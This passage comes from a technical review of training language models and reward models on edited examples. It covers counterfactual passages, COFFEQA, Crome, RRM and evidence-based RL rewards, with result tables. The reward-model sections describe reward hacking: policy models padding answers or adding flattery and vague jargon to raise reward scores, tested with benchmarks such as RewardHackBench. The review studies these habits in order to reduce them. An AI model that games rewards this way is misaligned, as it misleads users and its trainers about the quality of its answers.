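|---|---|
| Contains the answer | The correct answer |
| Edited to support another answer | The new answer |
| Doesn't answer the question | What the model answered from memory before this training |
| Missing | What the model answered from memory before this training |

The model also learns to report which kind of passage it received. For irrelevant passages, the target is the model's own earlier answer, even if it is wrong. Using the correct answer would reward the model for knowing something that the passage doesn't contain. Li and colleagues found that such training makes a model more likely to ignore useful passages too.

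In one example, an edited passage puts Roger Waters and David Gilmour in the Rolling Stones. The trained model named the Rolling Stones as its answer, while the untrained one answered "Pink Floyd". Another question asks how British art survived in Normandy, but the passage describes how Norman art survived in Britain. The untrained model copied "stonework and metalwork" from the passage, while the trained model answered "in museums" and marked the passage as irrelevant.

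*DisentQA* (2022) trained models to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. The memory answer should not depend on the passage, but it was slightly less accurate with a random passage than with none, and much more accurate with a true passage. When a passage is true, the two target answers are the same, so a model can do well in training by giving the passage's answer twice.

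Later, *Context-DPO* (2024) built ConFiQA, a benchmark of conflicts between passages and a model's memory, and used it to make preference pairs for training with DPO. The training made several popular models follow passages more closely without harming their general ability to write. The experiments concentrated on specific kinds of conflict, so the paper doesn't establish how well the training works with ordinary search results. Larger models tended to follow the passage less, as in Longpre and colleagues' tests.

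### Teaching a small model with edited pairs

In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) used edited passages for distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. They aimed to use 16 to 256 examples.

To make each edit, GPT-4o-mini first sorts the answer into one of five types (person, place, organization, date or number) and discards questions whose answers fit none of them. It then proposes a similar but different answer of the same type. Finally, it rewrites the passage to support the new answer, replacing the old answer and any wording that depends on it. The question and the rest of the passage stay the same.

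A filter then checks that the teacher responds to the edit. For the question $Q$, edited passage $C'$ and new answer $A'$, the filter computes

$$\text{CFD} = \frac{L(A' \mid Q, C')\,/\,L(A' \mid Q)}{\text{F1}(\hat{A}, A') + \delta}$$

$L$ is the teacher's loss on the new answer, which is lower when the teacher assigns that answer a higher probability. $\hat{A}$ is the answer the teacher gives, F1 measures its word overlap with $A'$, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The program keeps an edit if the score is at most 0.3.

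Suppose the teacher answers "Taiwan" exactly, so F1 is 1. If the passage lowers the teacher's loss on "Taiwan" from 5.0 to 0.5, the score is 0.1 and the edit is kept. If the passage only lowers the loss from 0.6 to 0.5, the score is 0.83 and the edit is discarded, because the teacher could nearly predict the answer without the passage.

Like the filter in DISCO, this filter removes edits that the checking model fails to follow. The filtering matters most for the Qwen2.5 teacher on the TriviaQA dataset, where it gave exactly the right answer for 73.5% of the original passages but only 31.5% of the edited ones. Because this teacher so often answers from memory instead of the edited passage, the student learns little from it about resisting memory.

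Training minimizes an even mix of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\ln p_s(A \mid Q, C)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_s)$$

The first term is the student's ordinary loss on the answer. The second measures how far the student's word probabilities $p_s$ are from the teacher's, $p_t$. The original and edited passages are separate examples, and no term compares them directly.

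Kehelella and Dutta support the method with a geometric argument. They treat all possible passages for a question as points, with a boundary where a model switches from one answer to the other. If the teacher and student agree on both passages of a pair, both boundaries must pass between them. If the passages in each pair are at most $\alpha$ apart, and every point on either boundary is within $\epsilon$ of such a crossing, the two boundaries are never more than $\alpha + \epsilon$ apart. But the method makes only one edited passage per question, which covers very little of the boundary, so $\epsilon$ could be large.

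The experiments used two teacher-student pairs, one from the T5 family and one from Qwen2.5. The three baselines distilled on real passages alone. Standard distillation copies the teacher's word probabilities, the layer-wise method also copies its internal activity, and the sequence-level method trains on answers the teacher generated. COFFEQA used the same total number of examples, half of them real and half edited versions of those. The scores are F1, averaged over five datasets and all training sizes.

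| Distillation method | T5, real only | T5, with edits | Qwen2.5, real only | Qwen2.5, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.4 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 67.7 |
| Layer-wise | 66.4 | 69.3 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Sequence-level | 68.6 | 70.5 | 67.2 | 67.9 |

On three datasets from other sources, the edits raised the average by 1.2 points for T5 and 0.7 for Qwen2.5. With only 16 examples, the edits lowered Qwen2.5's score by 0.8 points. On test passages with swapped answers, T5 improved from 66.7 to 69.6 and Qwen2.5 from 49.2 to 53.6. That test used the same five answer types as training, so it shows that the students can handle new swaps but not whether they can handle other kinds of edit.

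The baselines were weaker than they needed to be. Kehelella and Dutta chose the real examples on which the teacher was least certain, and these make poor training data. With standard distillation, the T5 student gave exactly the right answer 61.9% of the time after training on 16 such examples, but 55.6% after training on 256. COFFEQA used half as many of these examples, which could have helped by itself.

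Comparing each COFFEQA result with the baseline that had half as many examples removes that advantage, because both then used nearly the same real passages. These are the percentages of exactly right answers with standard distillation:

| Real examples | T5, real only | T5, plus one edit each | Qwen2.5, real only | Qwen2.5, plus one edit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 61.9 | 64.2 | 61.2 | 61.6 |
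| 32 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 61.8 |
| 64 | 54.8 | 59.7 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| 128 | 56.1 | 59.5 | 58.5 | 60.6 |

The edits helped in every row, but easier real examples may help more. In a separate experiment, students trained on 100 real examples scored 66.0 F1 when the teacher's predictions for them were least certain, and 72 to 73 when the predictions were more certain. COFFEQA's average for T5 with 128 examples was 68.0. Its edits make difficult examples more useful, but the results don't show that editing them works better than choosing easier ones.

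### What happens to memory

A model may learn to follow passages more closely without losing what it learned earlier. In *Understanding QA generation*, Azmary, Kayes and colleagues (2026) tested this in Bangla by training small models to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. A script swapped the names, places and numbers in existing passages, and for years it changed only the last digit. This produced 6,303 edited passages alongside 14,900 true ones.

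The table shows results on edited passages. GPT-4.1 rated how close each answer was to its target, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Passage answer: without edits in training | With edits | Memory answer: without edits in training | With edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaT5 small | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| BanglaT5 base | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| mT5 small | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Training on edited passages made the models better at using the passage. It raised the memory scores slightly, but they stayed very low except on true passages, where they were all between 0.74 and 0.82. A model can copy the answer from a true passage, so those higher scores are weak evidence of memory.

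Small models may not know many of the answers, and testing them without passages would show this. Larger models without special training did much better when prompted to reason step by step. Qwen2.5's memory score on edited passages was 0.78 with such a prompt and 0.31 without it. An edited passage doesn't necessarily stop a model from recalling the original fact, and a low score can mean that the model knows the fact but hasn't used it.

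### Searching from the start of training

Models can also learn to use evidence without edited pairs. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) added search results to the ordinary text used to pretrain a language model. A separate language model marked places where a search might help, such as just before Dante's date of birth, and wrote a query for each. The query and its search result went into the text at that point, and the original text continued after them. The model being pretrained had to predict the original text and the queries but not the search results, so it could benefit from a result without learning to reproduce it.

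They compared each model with a baseline trained with the same amount of computing power on text without searches. Both then had the same fine-tuning, which included many searches. To measure how the models responded to evidence, they took 1,000 facts from the training text, such as Einstein's birth in 1879, and had a language model edit the evidence to support a false value, such as 1889. The preference scores in the table are ln P(true value) − ln P(false value), so a negative score means the model gives the false value a higher probability. The last two columns give average accuracy on eight sets of questions.

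| Model | No evidence | True evidence | Edited evidence | Accuracy without search | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B baseline | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.82 | 17.7% | 33.6% |
| 1.4B with searches | 0.21 | 0.82 | −1.47 | 8.1% | 35.4% |
| 3.3B baseline | 0.38 | 0.46 | −0.57 | 15.4% | 36.8% |
| 3.3B with searches | 0.30 | 0.78 | −0.93 | 5.0% | 36.9% |

The search-trained models responded more strongly to both true and edited evidence. For the larger model, edited evidence made the false value 2.5 times as likely as the true one, compared with 1.8 times for the baseline. Its accuracy with search was about the same as the baseline's, but its accuracy without search was a third of the baseline's.

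Before fine-tuning, the baseline responded to true evidence just as strongly when the evidence came at the start of the text as when it came in the middle of a sentence. Its response to edited evidence was also no weaker. So some of the difference after fine-tuning may come from familiarity with the format.

The loss of accuracy without search also has more than one possible cause. The larger search-trained model was trained on 64 billion tokens (word pieces) of document text, compared with 99.8 billion for its baseline, because search results used part of the computing budget. But the accuracy gap was only 2.1 points before fine-tuning. Most of the loss appeared afterward, perhaps because the search-trained model had learned to rely on a search result before answering.

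### Following a passage and weighing it

In the swapped examples used for training, the correct answer is always the one in the passage, so a model that ignores its memory can get every example right. Real passages can be wrong, and how much to believe one depends on both its source and what the reader already knows. As in the masked sink example, the posterior odds are the evidence ratio times the prior odds.

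Suppose only two answers are possible, and the model is 99% sure of the old one. A passage supports the new answer, and its source is right 95% of the time, so the evidence ratio is 95/5 = 19. The odds in favor of the new answer are then 19 × 1/99, so its probability is 16%. If the source is right 99.9% of the time, the probability is 91%. A model that has only learned to follow passages would give the new answer in both cases. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, which assumes that the passage a model should follow is already known.

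In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models become more cautious when the evidence is absurd. They began with 203 questions from systematic reviews, each asking how a treatment compares with an alternative in one or more clinical trials. GPT-5-mini replaced the treatment throughout the question and the trial reports, using four kinds of replacement: made-up words, unrelated medical treatments, everyday objects and toxic substances. It refused to write three of the edited items, which left 809.

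Nine models chose between the answers "higher", "lower", "no difference" and "uncertain". Only some prompts included the trials, and one version encouraged skepticism. When given the edited trials, the models mostly reached the same conclusions as they had for the real treatment. Even with the skeptical prompt, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was, on average, 13 or more percentage points higher than its rate for the real treatments. Larger models, reasoning models and a medical model were no more sensitive to the edits.

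A model has no other information about a made-up word such as "blirbex", so it should rely on the trials it is given. It should be more cautious about mustard gas, but the models responded to both in much the same way. When trials were supplied, up to 80% of the responses about toxic substances did not indicate that anything was wrong. In one response, a model suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material.

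The researchers also examined the internal activity of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it processed trial reports edited to make a toaster the treatment. They trained a simple classifier on this activity to distinguish real treatments from everyday objects. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently identified "toaster" as a treatment. This didn't happen when they inserted the word at random into other trial reports. The result covers only one word in one model, and the classifier may have detected the word's role in the sentences, because "toaster" always appeared where a treatment belongs in the edited trials but could replace any noun in the random text.

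The questions also make it somewhat unclear what counts as a mistake. Many begin with "Given these studies", so a model's answer could accurately report the trials' findings without implying that toasters are an effective treatment. A careful answer would include both the finding and a warning. Mo and colleagues tried to produce such answers by flagging implausible evidence or by first asking the model for its own view. Both methods slightly increased expressions of uncertainty, but the models still tended to accept the evidence.

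Mo and colleagues did not train the models on edited passages, so the study doesn't show that doing so causes the problem. But training on swapped answers alone wouldn't correct the problem, because such training rewards the answer "Taiwan" however implausible the passage is.

To teach a model to weigh a passage against its own memory, a training set would need some false passages, clues to which ones are false, and target answers that sometimes differ from the passage's. Li and colleagues train on both true and false passages, but whenever a passage answers the question, the target is the passage's answer. They suggest that future work could teach models to rank sources, trusting some more than their own memory and others less.

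Ponkshe and colleagues' training data comes closer, because real search results vary in quality and the model must predict the original text even when a result is wrong or unhelpful. However, they filter out results that share few words with the text that follows, which probably removes many of the bad ones. They also trained a small model on summaries of the document itself, which contain the fact that the query asks for. This model relied more on the evidence but did worse with ordinary search results, apparently because its training had prepared it poorly for imperfect evidence. It answered 9.7% of factual questions correctly, compared with 12.2% for the model trained on retrieved text.

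### Edits beyond names and dates

Swapping answers also leaves an easy shortcut. In the World War I example, a model can succeed by finding the only country in the sentence other than the US, without understanding that the sentence describes a declaration of war. Other edits would expose this:

| Edit | Passage | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | The US declared war on Taiwan. | Whom did the US declare war on? | Taiwan |
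| Changed relation | Germany declared war on the US. | Who declared war? | Germany |
| Changed scope | The US considered declaring war on Germany. | Did the US declare war? | The passage doesn't say |
| Missing evidence | The US traded with Germany before the war. | Did the US declare war? | The passage doesn't say |

Tests of missing evidence are the most developed. Li and colleagues used empty passages, passages on unrelated topics and passages on the same topic that don't answer the question. The same-topic passages misled models most. *DisentQA* and the Bangla study also include random passages, and both train models to recognize when a passage doesn't contain an answer.

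Changed relations and scope get much less attention. COFFEQA excludes any question whose answer isn't a name, place, organization, date or number. The medical study goes beyond ordinary swaps by making the evidence implausible, but it changes only the treatment, not the trials' findings or the patients they apply to. Changing "reduced" to "increased" would test whether a model follows a changed relation, and changing "adults" to "children" would test whether it notices a change of scope.

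A model that handles swapped names may still fail on these edits, since the sentence-pair classifiers described earlier improved most on the type of edit they were trained on.

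## Reward models trained on edited answers

Developers fit reward models to ranked pairs of answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, and use the reward models' scores to train other language models. The methods described so far edited a passage, image or slide. Here the edited input is the answer being judged, and the evidence is whatever makes it a good answer to the question.

A reward model can often pick the preferred answer without judging its quality. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that the preferred answer was the longer one in about 60% of roughly 700,000 ranked pairs, so a program that only counted words would be right equally often. If a reward model learns to prefer longer answers, a language model trained on its scores can earn higher ones by padding its answers.

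*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured five such habits. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, more like a list, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, then rewrote each result to remove the feature. The test compared the two rewrites. Because the same model had produced both, traces of rewriting couldn't explain a preference for one. Four reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of the pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people also tended to like. When only one of two answers in the models' training data was a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

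The direct remedy is to train on such edits, with the padded or vaguer version marked as worse. This cut the average disagreement to 32.5% and barely changed scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But developers can only edit the features they know about.

### Answers moved to other questions

Liu and colleagues' method, RRM, moves existing answers to other questions without rewriting them, and it needs no list of bad habits. It ranks each new pair of answers by three rules. If both answers were written for the question, they keep their original ranking. If only one was, that one is ranked higher. If neither was, the pair is a tie.

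An answer that wins on its own question loses when it appears under a different question, so long answers lose as well as win. This evened out the lengths of winning and losing answers, much as rewriting the film reviews evened out how often "horror" appeared in positive and negative ones. It should do the same for any other feature that doesn't depend on the question.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, RRM raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. Its score rose by 14 points on harder chat questions but fell by 4 on reasoning. Language models trained with RRM's rankings wrote shorter answers, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

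Liu and colleagues also created an artificial pattern in the training data by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the preferred answers. They then used each reward model to select the best of 8 or 64 answers, some of which began with that phrase. RRM selected answers with the phrase less often than an ordinary reward model did, although its method did not specifically target the phrase.

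The tie pairs contributed little to these results. Without them, the adjusted win rate was 51.7% instead of 52.5%, and the score on a separate conversation test rose slightly. The larger weakness is that an answer about the wrong subject is easy to reject. Comparing a good answer about exercise with an answer about plumbing teaches a model to check the topic but not to notice a false statement about exercise.

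### Better and worse versions of one answer

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) added edits that teach such distinctions. Their method, Crome, from Google DeepMind, McGill University and Mila, starts with about 60,000 ranked pairs of answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash names five attributes that a good answer should have. It then rewrites the preferred answer to be worse on one attribute at a time, and the rejected answer to be better on one at a time. Each rewrite and its original form a new pair with an ordinary preference label.

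One question asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as qualities of a good answer. The preferred answer says that greenhouse gases "trap heat in the atmosphere". The less accurate version says that they "make the sky brighter" and that global warming has one major cause. The table and most of the wording stay the same, so a reward model can't use them to rank the pair.

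Some edits also change attributes they were meant to leave alone. The less concise version adds a chatty opening and repeats itself, as intended. But it also adds that sunlight "is reflected back, causing warming" when trees are gone, right after stating that cleared land reflects less sunlight. This contradiction means the edit changed accuracy as well as conciseness. A language model that checked the edits for such side effects passed this one.

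The tie pairs put two answers to one question, original or edited, under an unrelated question. In an example from the conference version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026), two summaries of a Renaissance comedy appear under a question about computer cables. Neither summary helps answer that question, so the reward model should score them equally.

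Training minimizes one loss for the ranked pairs and another for the ties:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{ranked}} \ln\sigma(r_w - r_l)\; -\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{tied}}\big[\ln\sigma(r_1 - r_2) + \ln\sigma(r_2 - r_1)\big]$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the better and worse answers, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of two tied answers, and $\lambda$ is 1. The loss for a tie is smallest when its two rewards are equal. (The paper prints the second sum with an extra minus sign, which would reward large gaps between tied answers.)

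To see what each kind of pair adds, suppose a reward model scores answers as $a$ × accuracy + $b$ × length.

| Pair | Difference in accuracy | Difference in length | Gap in reward | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: winner is more accurate and longer | 1 | 1 | $a + b$ | Raising $a$ or $b$ |
| Edited: only accuracy differs | 1 | 0 | $a$ | Raising $a$ |
| Tied: both answers irrelevant | 0 | 1 | $b$ | Moving $b$ toward 0 |

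The original pairs can't separate accuracy from length. The edited pairs raise the reward model's weight on accuracy but don't change its weight on length, which only the tie pairs lower.

Before training, a filter removes pairs that would teach the model little. A plain reward model, trained only on the original data, estimates the probability that each answer wins. The filter keeps a pair only if that estimate is more than 0.2 away from the target, which is 1 for the better answer and 0.5 for a tie. For example, it drops an edited pair if the plain model already gives the better answer a probability of 0.9, but keeps it if the probability is 0.6. Before filtering, the edited data is about ten times the size of the original data. The final training set, including the originals, is about 3.5 times the size of the original data.

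DISCO and COFFEQA used the opposite rule to Crome's, keeping edits that a checking model already followed. Crome's filter keeps the harder cases, but it also tends to keep mislabeled ones, because a plain model will often disagree with a wrong label.

### Results on RewardBench and in choosing answers

Srivastava and colleagues tested three base models and two designs, one that compares two answers directly and one that scores each answer separately. The baselines were the plain model and RRM, retrained on the same original data. Scores are the percentage of RewardBench pairs ranked correctly, averaged over its four categories. The last two columns compare Crome with RRM in percentage points.

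| Base model and design | Plain | RRM | Crome | Safety | Harder chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, compares | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | +12.4 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, scores | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | +10.9 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, compares | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 | +7.0 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scores | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | +6.5 | −1.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, compares | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 | +7.5 | +6.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, scores | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | +9.9 | +4.3 |

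The 2025 abstract reports that Crome gained up to 5.4 points over RRM on average, 13.2 on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. The results table gives 5.3, 12.4 and 7.1, and the conference version uses these figures. In the table's first row, RRM did worse on safety than the plain model, so Crome's safety gain over the plain model was smaller, at 9.7 points. On harder chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six comparisons.

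Reward models are mainly used to choose answers or to train models to write better ones, so Srivastava and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection. Gemma-2-9B generated N answers to each RewardBench question, each reward model picked one, and GPT-4 compared the picks. With 4 answers per question, GPT-4 rated Crome's pick better in 28% of cases and RRM's better in 14%, with the rest tied. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%.

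Crome won about two thirds of the cases that weren't ties at both list sizes. The main change with the longer list was that ties became less common, as one would expect when two models have more answers to choose from. The paper nevertheless treats the steady gains as evidence that Crome resists rare spurious features, which are more likely to turn up among many answers.

On harmful requests, every reward model's choices became less safe as the number of answers (N) grew. The share of successful attacks rose less with Crome, from 32.2% with 2 answers to 39.4% with 32, than with RRM, from 32.5% to 41.7%. Crome chose refusals to harmless requests about as often as the others did, and it chose correct solutions to school mathematics problems more often than both baselines.

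### Robustness to features that no one edited

Crome's edits never target spurious features, but Srivastava and colleagues claim that the edits still make a model robust to them. This claim matters most for transfer, and they support it with a theorem about an idealized reward model. The error in the model's learned weights depends mainly on the number of attributes that matter, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious ones. The proof assumes that changing an attribute that matters never changes a spurious one, so the two versions of an answer share all their spurious features, which cancel when the two are compared. Real edits break this assumption because a fuller explanation is usually longer, so Crome also uses its edited pairs as ties under unrelated questions.

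The main experimental evidence comes from reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's questions and answers in ways that should not affect the ranking. Some changes add quotation marks, typos or a random Twitter handle. Others paraphrase the text, or write "# bad" after each line of correct code. One adds "and false is not true", the phrase that misled the sentence-pair classifiers described earlier. The original test data weren't public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt them from the description. These are the results for the Gemma-2-9B models that compare answers:

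| Reward model | UltraFeedback, new pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

Crome did best on 21 of the 23 kinds of change, but slightly worse than the others on new pairs from its own training source. This fits the claim, because a model that stops using spurious features should lose a little where those features still help and gain elsewhere.

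Some of Crome's advantage over RRM on reWordBench comes from higher general accuracy. Crome led by 8.0 points on the altered text, but it also led by 5.3 points on the unaltered text. The remaining 2.7 points are better evidence of robustness. Among models that score answers separately, Crome led by 4.1 points on altered text and 2.0 on unaltered text.

Length and formatting are also poor examples of unedited features. In the global warming example, Gemini listed format and conciseness among the attributes that matter, and Crome trained on an answer with its table removed and on a padded answer. Its resistance to padding may therefore come from training on padded answers. Twitter handles and misleading code comments are better examples, since a list of what makes a good answer is unlikely to include them.

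The tie pairs seem to help Crome but not RRM. Srivastava and colleagues compared training on edited pairs alone with four versions that added ties, and all four did better on both RewardBench and reWordBench. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench score. The best reWordBench score came from ties in which a language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. Both answers are then relevant and about equally good, so the reward model must ignore style when comparing relevant answers, as it will have to do in use.

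Training a reward model to score answers equally under an unrelated question doesn't necessarily remove its preference for bullet points. Suppose a model gives every irrelevant answer a score of zero and adds a point for bullet points whenever the answer is relevant. It satisfies all such ties and still favors bullet points. Srivastava and colleagues describe the lesson similarly, saying that bullet points should earn a reward only if the content is relevant. The ties remove the preference only if what the model learns from irrelevant answers carries over to relevant ones, and the results suggest that it partly does.

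The gains may also come from the language model that writes the edits. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Crome still beat RRM, which Srivastava and colleagues take as a sign that its causal design matters more than the editor's knowledge. But the lead shrank by more than half, so the editor matters a great deal. RRM adds no new text, so only Crome's reward model learned from Gemini's judgments about what makes an answer better or worse. A fairer baseline would train on ordinary answers that Gemini had ranked.

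Five attributes per question may leave out an important one, and the sentence-pair experiments showed that editing only some of the relevant features can do harm.

### Recovering the question from the answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, published in April 2026, train the reward model without editing any answers. They first train a separate decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the question from an answer. Each of its 20,000 training questions has four answers by different writers. What the four have in common is mostly the question, while padding and flattery vary, so the decoder learns to ignore them. Its error $s$ then shows how poorly an answer reflects its question, and the reward model's loss becomes

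$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\big((r_w - r_l) + k\,(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. If the preferred answer reflects the question better, $s_w - s_l$ is negative, and the model needs a larger gap in reward to reach the same loss. If it reflects the question worse, a smaller gap is enough. A preference that may have come from length or tone therefore has less influence on training.

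The decoder ranked the original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. It did no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. It can detect padding and flattery, but the reward model still has to learn quality from the human rankings.

With Gemma-2-9B, the method ranked 86.8% of RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 85.9% for RRM and 83.2% for a plain model. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, it scored 74.5%, below RRM's 75.5%. Its safety scores were lower than the plain model's at both sizes. A refusal reflects a harmful question less well than a compliant answer does, so the method can weaken the preference for refusing. Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term in extreme cases, which only partly solves the problem.

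They also tested the larger model on edited answers. When longer and shorter versions had the same content, the plain model scored 24.6% and theirs scored 48.0%, where a model with no length preference would score 50%. When one long version stayed on topic and another drifted, their model preferred the first in 64.2% of cases and the plain model in 50.0%. The first result is strong evidence against a length habit in their model. The second is weaker, because their model still chose the drifting answer in more than a third of cases.

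### Finding a reward model's criteria

Minimal edits can also reveal what an existing reward model rewards. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to name specific behaviors that might explain why one answer scored higher than another. A second language model then adds each behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. The researchers used DPO to train the first model to favor explanations that passed.

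For one reward model, FsfairX, a 4-billion-parameter explainer passed 32% of the time before this training and 48% after it. GPT-4o passed 36% of the time. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, a quarter of explanations would pass by chance. An earlier method that chose from a fixed list of attributes passed 21% of the time, which is no better than chance.

He and colleagues used 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, to identify six habits that have little to do with quality. They include padding, repeating the user's own details, mentioning related topics no one asked about, and stating a precise level of confidence. The edits that show these habits can be as small as changing "can" to "should" in "You can expect around 70% accuracy," which makes the answer more assertive without adding information. Running the same search on a model trained with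 Crome would show which habits remain.

He and colleagues then added the habits to rejected answers and trained three reward models to keep preferring the better answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. RewardHackBench tests whether a reward model favors answers that only look good, and one of its categories covers broken reasoning.

| Reward model | All: before | Ordinary data | Added habits | Broken reasoning: before | Ordinary data | Added habits |
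|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 77.9 | 79.3 | 84.3 |
| Skywork (Qwen3-1.7B) | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 77.9 |

Ordinary data accounts for 60–70% of the overall gain in each row, a comparison that the Crome experiments lack. The broken-reasoning scores are more relevant to transfer, because none of the six habits involves faulty reasoning. Two of the three models improved on broken reasoning by four or five points more than they did with ordinary data. The percentages fit a category of 140 items, so those gains would be six or seven answers each. A reward model that stops giving credit for polish may depend more on the argument, but the third model didn't improve at all.

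## Reinforcement learning that rewards dependence on evidence

When a question has a known correct answer, developers can train a model without a reward model. They let it attempt the question several times and reward the attempts that end in the right answer. Most of the methods in this section build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same question. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $R_i$, its advantage is

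$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

### How a reward for the right answer can strengthen the prior

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, each time with a retrieved document. In four attempts it answers from memory, and all four are right. In the other four it relies on the document but misreads it once, so three are right. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.38, and the wrong one has −2.65. The average is 0.38 for the attempts from memory and −0.38 for those that used the document, so training moves the model toward answering from memory. On questions where memory is wrong, training moves it toward using the document. If all eight attempts are right, every advantage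 is zero and training does not discourage guessing.

*Evidence-RL* formalizes this argument for images. For a fixed question and answer, a reward that depends only on the text is the same whether or not the model used the image, however good the judge of the text is. But this result applies only to attempts that give the same answer. Over many questions, a model that uses the image will be right more often where the prior fails, and edited twins would supply such questions.

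Without twins, a model can come to rely more on memory during training. Guo and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify search agents' attempts as based mainly on retrieved text or mainly on memory. One agent was trained with IGPO, an earlier method that also rewards each step for making the correct answer more likely. The share of its attempts based mainly on memory rose over training, even among those that ended in the right answer.

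### Scoring the next action with the text masked

Guo and colleagues' own method, CIPO, is the masking reward introduced in the first section. After each search, the agent reads the retrieved text $E$ and writes its next action $a$, which consists of some reasoning and usually another search. The action's score is the difference in its log-likelihood with the text visible and masked, averaged over tokens:

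$$s = \frac{1}{m}\Big[\ln \pi(a \mid h, E) - \ln \pi(a \mid h, M(E))\Big]$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens in the action, $h$ is everything before the retrieved text, and $\pi$ is a frozen copy of the agent. $M(E)$ means that the retrieved text stays in place but the model can't use it when computing the probability of the action.

For example, suppose the question asks where the director of a film was born. The first search returns a page that names the director as Anna Berg, and the agent next searches for "Anna Berg birthplace". With one token per word and the reasoning left out, the probabilities might be:

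| Token | Text visible | Text masked | Difference in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.50 | 0.01 | 3.91 |
| Berg | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| birthplace | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The score is the average of the last column, 1.53. An agent that had already chosen another director from memory would search for that name whether or not it saw the page, so its score would be close to zero.

CIPO standardizes these scores within each group of 16 attempts, and separately standardizes the final-answer rewards in the same way. An action's credit is its own standardized reward plus all the later ones, so a correct final answer also raises the credit of the searches that led to it.

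The log-likelihood difference before division by $m$, averaged over the actions the agent might take, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's behavior with and without the text. Like paired sensitivity, it doesn't measure whether the change in behavior is an improvement.

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the first four question sets in the table and tested it on all seven. The scores are F1.

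| Test | GRPO, answer reward only | IGPO | CIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 41.1 | 44.7 | 46.7 |
| TriviaQA | 65.5 | 68.3 | 72.6 |
| HotpotQA | 44.4 | 48.2 | 52.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 34.6 | 38.5 | 46.0 |
| MuSiQue | 25.5 | 21.3 | 32.2 |
| Bamboogle | 47.6 | 50.1 | 55.2 |
| PopQA | 41.7 | 48.8 | 48.2 |
| Average | 42.9 | 45.7 | 50.4 |

CIPO beat plain GRPO on every test, including the three it had not trained on, and each training step took only 5% longer. GRPO's average of 42.9 is the better baseline for measuring CIPO's gain. The paper's ablation lists a lower average, 37.2, for the answer reward alone, but that row repeats the scores of another system, Search-R1, on all seven tests.

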